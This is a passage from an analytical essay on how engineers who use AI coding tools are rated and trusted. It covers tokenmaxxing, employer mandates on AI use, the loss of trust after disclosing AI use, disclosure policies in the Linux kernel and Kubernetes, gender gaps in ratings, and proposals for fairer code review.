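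Scoring people on how much they use a tool gives them a reason to use it more than they need to. In *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to look like heavy AI users. Two years earlier, in 2024, engineers at the Chinese company had worried about appearing to use AI too much.

Both Microsoft and Meta then moved away from rewarding heavy AI use. In August 2026, Microsoft limited its engineers' spending on AI and told them that maximum use was not the goal, although it still wanted to be an "AI-first" company, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. A month later, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", WIRED reported. According to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, Meta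 asked managers to look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems instead. By then, AI agents were helping with 93% of Meta's code changes, so managers would have learned very little from measuring who used AI.

These rules may have weakened the competence penalty for reasons unrelated to familiarity. When an employer requires AI, the requirement explains why an engineer used it, so a reviewer need not assume that the engineer couldn't manage without help. The Chinese company promoted its assistant but left the choice to each engineer, so reviewers could still take its use as a sign that the engineer needed help.

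However, rules requiring AI use can't make people approve of it. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reports that Microsoft workers published an open letter in November 2026 complaining that "enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse". The letter doesn't show how many engineers agree with it, but it is a reminder that people can resent AI even in a workforce where nearly everyone uses it. They might blame their employer without thinking less of colleagues who use the tools, or they might also come to dislike colleagues who are enthusiastic about them.

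### Penalties for not using AI

Some employers now punish engineers for avoiding AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. According to Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described rewards for heavy AI users at Meta and criticism of workers who held back.

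The cybersecurity company Mimecast has a subtler version of this. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, quotes its vice-president of AI acceleration, Tim Seamans, as saying that the company doesn't reward people for how much they use AI or how much time it saves. But employees who don't embrace an "AI-native mindset" would tend towards a rating of under-delivering. Managers also get regular reports on each employee's AI use, and a manager could easily give those reports some weight, whatever the official policy.

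Penalties for low AI use can be unfair in new ways. About two dozen employees sued Meta in July 2026, arguing that their layoffs in May broke antidiscrimination law. According to WIRED, they claim that heavy use earned people labels such as "AI Native", and that workers on health or family leave couldn't build up any use. Meta denies the allegations and told WIRED that it never used the labels to evaluate performance. Yet the guidance Meta replaced in September had referred to both "usage of AI" and the "AI Native" designation.

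If the employer in the company study had also applied such a rule, marking down every engineer who had never tried the assistant by the end of 2024, it would have penalised 69% of the women and 57% of the men. A woman who used AI to avoid that penalty could still have been judged less competent by her reviewers.

All of these penalties come from employers. There is much less evidence that colleagues look down on engineers who work without AI. Molly Sands, who heads the research group at Atlassian that ran the email experiment, says that in her part of the technology industry, someone who doesn't use AI at all is "the one who has to explain yourself". But the Microsoft experiment suggests that reviewers there had not begun to look down on non-users by late 2025. Even at the upper end of its range, AI users have an advantage of only 0.061 units, about a third of the advantage of a senior title.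 The experiment tested only a single piece of work without AI, though, and colleagues might react differently to someone who refused to use AI for months.

Where AI is routine, people may care more about how a colleague uses it than about whether they use it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. Employees expected anyone who passed on AI-supported work to, among other things, prepare it carefully and take responsibility for it. The study didn't measure opinions of people who avoid AI. The paper also cites a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that someone else has to sort out. Recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. An engineer whose colleagues all use AI might lose no respect for using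 it too, but might lose a lot for sending a reviewer 800 lines she hadn't read.

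## Should AI use be disclosed, and how can evaluation be made fair?

Reviewers often can't tell from finished code whether AI helped to write it, so many software projects now require contributors to say so. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, mostly from popular open-source projects. Of these, 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbade it. The researchers tracked the history of 92 policy files and found that 84 dated from 2026.

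Companies face the same choice. Disclosing AI use may help the reviewer, but it may also lead others to respect the author less, and women may lose more respect than men.

### How colleagues find out

Colleagues can learn about someone's AI use in several ways:

- The author writes a sentence about it in the commit message or the description of the pull request.
- The AI tool adds a line to the commit that names the tool as a co-author. The author can delete this line but may not notice it.
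- The employer runs a dashboard that shows managers how much each engineer uses AI. A count of prompts doesn't show which pieces of work AI helped with.
- Someone finds out, for example by recognising the style of the code or running an AI detector.

When policies specify where to disclose AI use, the place is usually the pull request description (64.7% of the places named) or the commit message (26.7%). Hora and colleagues found much less agreement about what to disclose. Policies called for the tool's name more than twice as often as they explicitly called for how much of the work it had done, although the amount matters far more to someone judging the author.

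### Trust falls after disclosure

People tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found this in all 13 of their pre-registered experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Like the 9% drop in competence ratings at the Chinese company, these percentages depend on where the rating scale starts, so comparing them doesn't show which penalty is larger.

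Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. In the experiments, published in OBHDP (2025), it also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an employer can't assume that a rule requiring everyone to disclose will protect the people who follow it.

Being exposed by someone else was worse still. In an article for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann concluded that being upfront may be the better policy. But that depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose disclosing AI use costs a person *D* in trust, exposure costs *E*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Someone who cares only about being trusted does better by hiding their AI use whenever

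*q × E < D*

If disclosure costs 16% and exposure costs 24% (a made-up figure), hiding is the better bet unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of trust will last. Butler and colleagues infer from the 2025 experiments that it will, because evaluators who viewed technology favourably also trusted AI users less, although the drop was smaller. Reimann told Ober that the same was true of people who used AI often. The penalty may therefore persist even as people become more familiar with AI.

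However, using AI often is different from working where everyone uses it openly, and Microsoft's engineers imposed no detectable competence penalty. Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), also gives a reason to expect the loss of trust to shrink. They found that people who disclosed AI use seemed to be working in a less typical way, which made them seem less committed and less authentic, and therefore less trustworthy. If people lose trust because AI use seems unusual, the effect should weaken as AI use becomes common. But in their article for general readers, Schilke and Reimann said it was unclear whether the penalty would fade.

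### The case for requiring disclosure

The argument for mandatory disclosure in software has three main premises:

1. Reviewers have little time, and knowing that AI helped tells them where to look for errors.
2. Authors must answer for their code, so they have to understand it.
3. Projects receive more poor AI-written code than their maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, can handle.

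Reviewers' time is scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that AI has made code easy to produce, but reviewing it still takes human attention. Reviewers may also no longer be able to tell from the code how much effort its author made or how well the author understands it.

Disclosure can show reviewers where to look if it is detailed enough. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), suggests that contributors name the tools, include the prompts, identify the affected parts and explain how they tested them. These details would help a reviewer. A bare statement that AI was involved would be much less useful where nearly everyone uses AI, but some maintainers still want one. In an email quoted by Stoakes (2026), the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that all he wanted was the "signal"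 that someone was using a language model, so that he could review the code accordingly.

Accountability is a better reason to question authors about their code than to make them disclose AI use. The Kubernetes project, which maintains an open-source system for running software across many machines, explains in *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) that if something breaks, a person must understand why and be able to fix it. Contributors must therefore answer review comments themselves, and reviewers close the pull request if its author can't explain the changes. This rule would work without disclosure, because reviewers can question every author. Testing an author's understanding directly is also fairer than guessing at it from their choice of tool.

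Maintainers also receive many poor submissions. cURL, a project that makes data-transfer software, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, attribute this to a surge of low-quality AI-generated reports that took up maintainers' time and produced few useful findings.

The kernel guidelines explicitly allow maintainers to review AI-generated code at a lower priority, ask for extra testing or reject it outright. Because a label could lead to this treatment, contributors have an obvious reason to leave it off.

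The CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, calls disclosure "trust infrastructure" in *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026). That may be compatible with Schilke and Reimann's results. If everyone discloses AI use, maintainers may trust contributors more as a group, which would benefit every contributor, while still trusting each person who discloses it a little less.

### The case against

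Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer, made the main objection to the disclosure rule in a July 2026 discussion. He argued that nobody can enforce it, because authors can deny using AI and maintainers can't definitively prove that they did. In his view, the rule therefore penalises people who disclose, so people won't do it. Pinchart (2026), another kernel developer, replied that hiding AI use also carries a penalty, since maintainers will apply a higher standard to anyone they think is deceiving them. Pinchart couldn't say which penalty would be larger but hoped that most people who knew the rule would follow it.

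If honest people disclose more often than careless ones, labels can also mislead reviewers. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests. In 60 of them, the author used AI and checked the code carefully. In another 20, the author used AI and barely looked at the result, and in the last 20 the author didn't use AI. If 80% of the careful AI users disclose it but only 20% of the careless ones do, the reviewers see this:

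| | Labelled as AI-assisted | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful AI use | 48 | 12 |
| Careless AI use | 4 | 16 |
| No AI | 0 | 20 |
| Share that is careless | 8% | 33% |

A reviewer who checked the labelled code more closely would be checking the wrong code. If everyone disclosed their AI use, 25% of the labelled code and none of the unlabelled code would be careless, so the extra scrutiny would make sense.

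Labels that AI tools add automatically could have the opposite bias. A careless author will probably leave the co-author line in, while someone worried about their reputation will delete it. Kubernetes bans these lines, so leaving one in is also a sign that the author hasn't read the rules.

Mandatory disclosure may also harm some groups more than others. Butler and colleagues note that Gai, Hou and Tu warned about this. In the company experiment, the gap between men's and women's competence ratings was 0.35 points without AI and 0.77 with it. If the larger penalty for women is real, requiring every AI user to disclose would widen the gap for the women who had not disclosed their use before. But the rule would do less harm in a workplace like Microsoft's, where the AI label had no detectable effect.

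### What the rules ask for

The Linux kernel and Kubernetes both require disclosure, but in different forms. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" tag to the commit. Kubernetes forbids such tags and requires a statement in the pull request description. Cosgrove's *Updates to the AI usage policy* gives two reasons for the ban. AI can't be listed as a co-author because it can't sign the legal agreement that covers contributions, and companies could use tags to advertise that Kubernetes endorses their products.

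The kernel's developers had a similar worry about advertising. An earlier version of the rule required the name of the tool and the version of the model. In July 2026, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, arguing that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag was free advertising and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Kroah-Hartman objected, and later that month Corbet (2026) posted a patch that shortened the tag to "LLM", for large language model. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting code, which would defeat the purpose of keeping a record.

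Neither tag shows how much the AI did. Pinchart quotes a suggestion from the kernel discussion to add a short explanation, such as "translate commit message" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, has tried listing the tasks, such as design, code generation and tests, in brackets. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project called picoclaw that makes contributors choose one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written.

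Disclosing how much of the work AI did could make judgements of the author fairer. Reviewers at the Chinese company had to guess this, and probably guessed too high. But people trusted AI users less even when the AI had only proofread their work, so a more precise label may not remove the whole penalty. Neither the experiment at the Chinese company nor the one at Microsoft varied how much AI had supposedly done.

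The smallest uses of AI may not need a label. The kernel guidelines exempt spelling corrections, completing variable names and filling in trivial patterns. Much of what the company's assistant did in 2024 might have been exempt under those guidelines.

The label's location also matters. The kernel developer Christian Brauner asked why information that is useful mainly during review should stay in the project's permanent history. Pinchart would prefer to put it in the cover letter, a message that accompanies a set of changes but isn't kept in that history. Reviewers could then take AI use into account without it staying permanently on the author's record.

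### How AI-written code fares in review

Pull requests written by AI agents were less likely than human-written ones to receive direct feedback from a person, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and other AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest.

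This could be a penalty for using AI, but the code was different too. Some AI-generated changes may have been too trivial or too poor to be worth reviewing. We can also learn little from the comparison about an engineer who writes most of the code and uses AI for the rest.

Reviewers report holding AI-written code to a higher standard. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), respondents were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written code than from human-written code when they were still unsure about it. Yet their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both. They apparently look for the same faults but want more reassurance that a person has checked for them. These self-reports may be inaccurate, since participants in the eye-tracking study did not know how often they looked at authors' photos.

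An older experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues summarise, comes closer to isolating the label's effect. Engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than patches labelled as human-written. In that experiment the machine had supposedly worked alone, whereas the Microsoft label named a human author who had used AI as a tool. A label that presents the human as clearly in charge may therefore do less damage, although the two experiments were also years apart.

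### Two meanings of fair evaluation

A company that wants to treat AI users fairly first has to decide what fairness means. Two definitions are useful here:

- *Equal ratings for equal work.* The authors of identical code get the same rating, whoever they are and whether or not they used AI.
- *Equal treatment of groups.* Men and women who use AI to the same extent get the same average rating.

The company's reviewers met neither standard. If they had taken 0.62 points off every AI user and otherwise rated everyone the same way, they would have treated men and women equally but still given unequal ratings for equal work.

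The definitions conflict when one group's work is better. Suppose fear of a penalty stops all but the strongest women from using AI. The women who do use it write code that deserves an average rating of 7.4, while the men who use it write code that deserves 7.0. Reviewers who judge only the code will give women a higher average rating, which fails the test of equal averages. To pass it, they would have to rate a woman lower than a man for the same work.

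Engineers almost never submit identical code, so a company can compare average ratings much more easily than ratings of equal work. A human resources team that found an average of 7.0 for both men and women would probably conclude that the ratings were fair, even if reviewers were underrating every woman by 0.4 points.

Reviewers deciding whether to accept code should rate equal work equally, whether or not AI helped to write it. When they judge an engineer's ability, they can reasonably give less credit for code written with AI, but the reduction should be the same for a man and a woman who had the same help.

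### Auditing teams

According to LeadDev's summary, the Harvard Business Review article makes three proposals. Companies should find the teams where the penalty is likely to be largest and encourage people there to use AI, get more employees using AI with the help of influential colleagues, and remove the "AI-assisted" label from work. The company study helped inspire these proposals but didn't test any of them.

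Auditing teams is sensible, but encouraging the people most at risk to use AI could backfire. If reviewers on a team mark women down by 0.83 points for using AI, persuading women to use it will expose them to the judgement they feared. The company should first change how the reviewers judge people.

Amy Diehl, chief information officer at Wilson College, suggested to LeadDev that reviewers ask themselves whether they would judge the same work differently if a man had done it. The question is easy to ask, but reviewers may not be able to answer it honestly. Each reviewer in the company experiment saw only one author, so the experiment can't show whether asking this question would change their ratings.

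### Hiding the label or the author

Removing the label has better support than the other proposals. In Almog's experiment, freelancers relied on AI more and gave more accurate answers when they believed the evaluator couldn't see how much they had used it. The benefit for ratings is less certain, because every version of the company experiment included a statement about AI. Reviewers who see no label may guess whether AI was used. If they assume that women rely on AI more, as the company's reviewers seemed to, a woman who wrote all her own code could get less credit for it.

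Removing the label also conflicts with rules many projects have adopted. A company could compromise by telling the code's reviewer about AI use but keeping the information out of performance appraisals. The reviewer's opinion could still reach the manager through peer feedback, but an appraisal committee that had never met the author would at least not see the label.

Another option is to hide the author's name. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried this in a field experiment at Google and found that reviewers could often guess who had written the code. This is unsurprising, since people on a small team know who is working on what. Anonymity should help more when the reviewer and the author rarely work together, which is also when reviewers know the least about the author beyond a name or a title.

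If the author's name were hidden, a reviewer could still think less of an author who used AI, but wouldn't know who that author was. Hiding the name would also remove cues unrelated to AI. At Microsoft, a junior title lowered ratings of identical code, while the AI label made no detectable difference. Butler and colleagues therefore ask which facts about an author, if any, a review tool should display. Hiding job titles might do more for fairness than hiding AI use.

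Anonymous review is a problem for projects that want authors to take responsibility for their code. A review tool could pass questions to an unnamed author, but a manager deciding on a promotion eventually has to know who did the work.

### Judging results

Companies could also ask reviewers to judge the work without considering which tools were used. This might help, because the AI label barely changed ratings of the code in the company experiment.

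But people may still react to AI use when they can see it, as the workers in Almog's experiment did despite knowing how accurate each person had been. A company that wants to judge results may therefore have to leave AI use off the form, not just tell evaluators to ignore it.

Results also don't fully show a person's ability, especially when the next job is different. Kubernetes' practice of asking authors to explain their changes would give reviewers better evidence of what a person understands. For this to be fair, reviewers would have to ask everyone, including people who say they didn't use AI. If they questioned only AI users, or questioned women more often, the extra work would be another penalty.

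### Respected colleagues and managers

Visible AI use by respected colleagues might change what reviewers think of it. It is harder to believe that only weak engineers use AI after watching the team's best engineer use it every day. Schilke and Reimann similarly recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate at work, which they think could reduce the loss of trust. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in their experiments.

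If nearly all the respected colleagues who use AI are men, reviewers may come to accept AI use from men but remain suspicious of it from women. If the company's reviewers had stopped penalising men for using AI while penalising women as before, the average penalty would have fallen, but the gap between men and women who used AI would have grown from 0.77 to 1.18 points.

Simply telling people that everyone is competent may not work either, since a similar reassurance made no detectable difference to Almog's freelancers.

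Employees use AI much more when their managers support it. Makridis analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after adjusting for demographics and other workplace practices. Only 26% of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear strategy, up from 15% in 2024.

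Makridis explains the pattern with a model in which employees use AI until the benefit of using it a bit more no longer outweighs the drawbacks. Clear guidance increases the benefit, and trust reduces the drawbacks because employees worry less that early mistakes will damage their careers. A fear of seeming incompetent would fit into the model as another drawback.

However, the 27-point difference comes from comparing different people, so having a strategy may not have caused it. Employees who use AI every day are more likely to have heard of their employer's plans for it. Employers may also write clear strategies mainly where AI is already useful. Makridis found that employees were more likely to perceive a clear strategy where managers gave them useful feedback, and suggests that they infer the strategy more from how managers behave than from official policy. This might help explain why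 the Chinese company's year of promotion persuaded so few engineers.

The Gallup surveys measured what employees did and how they felt, not what colleagues thought of them. Managers who make engineers more comfortable using AI may not get reviewers to judge those who use it less harshly. If engineers become more comfortable but reviewers don't change, more engineers will face the penalty.
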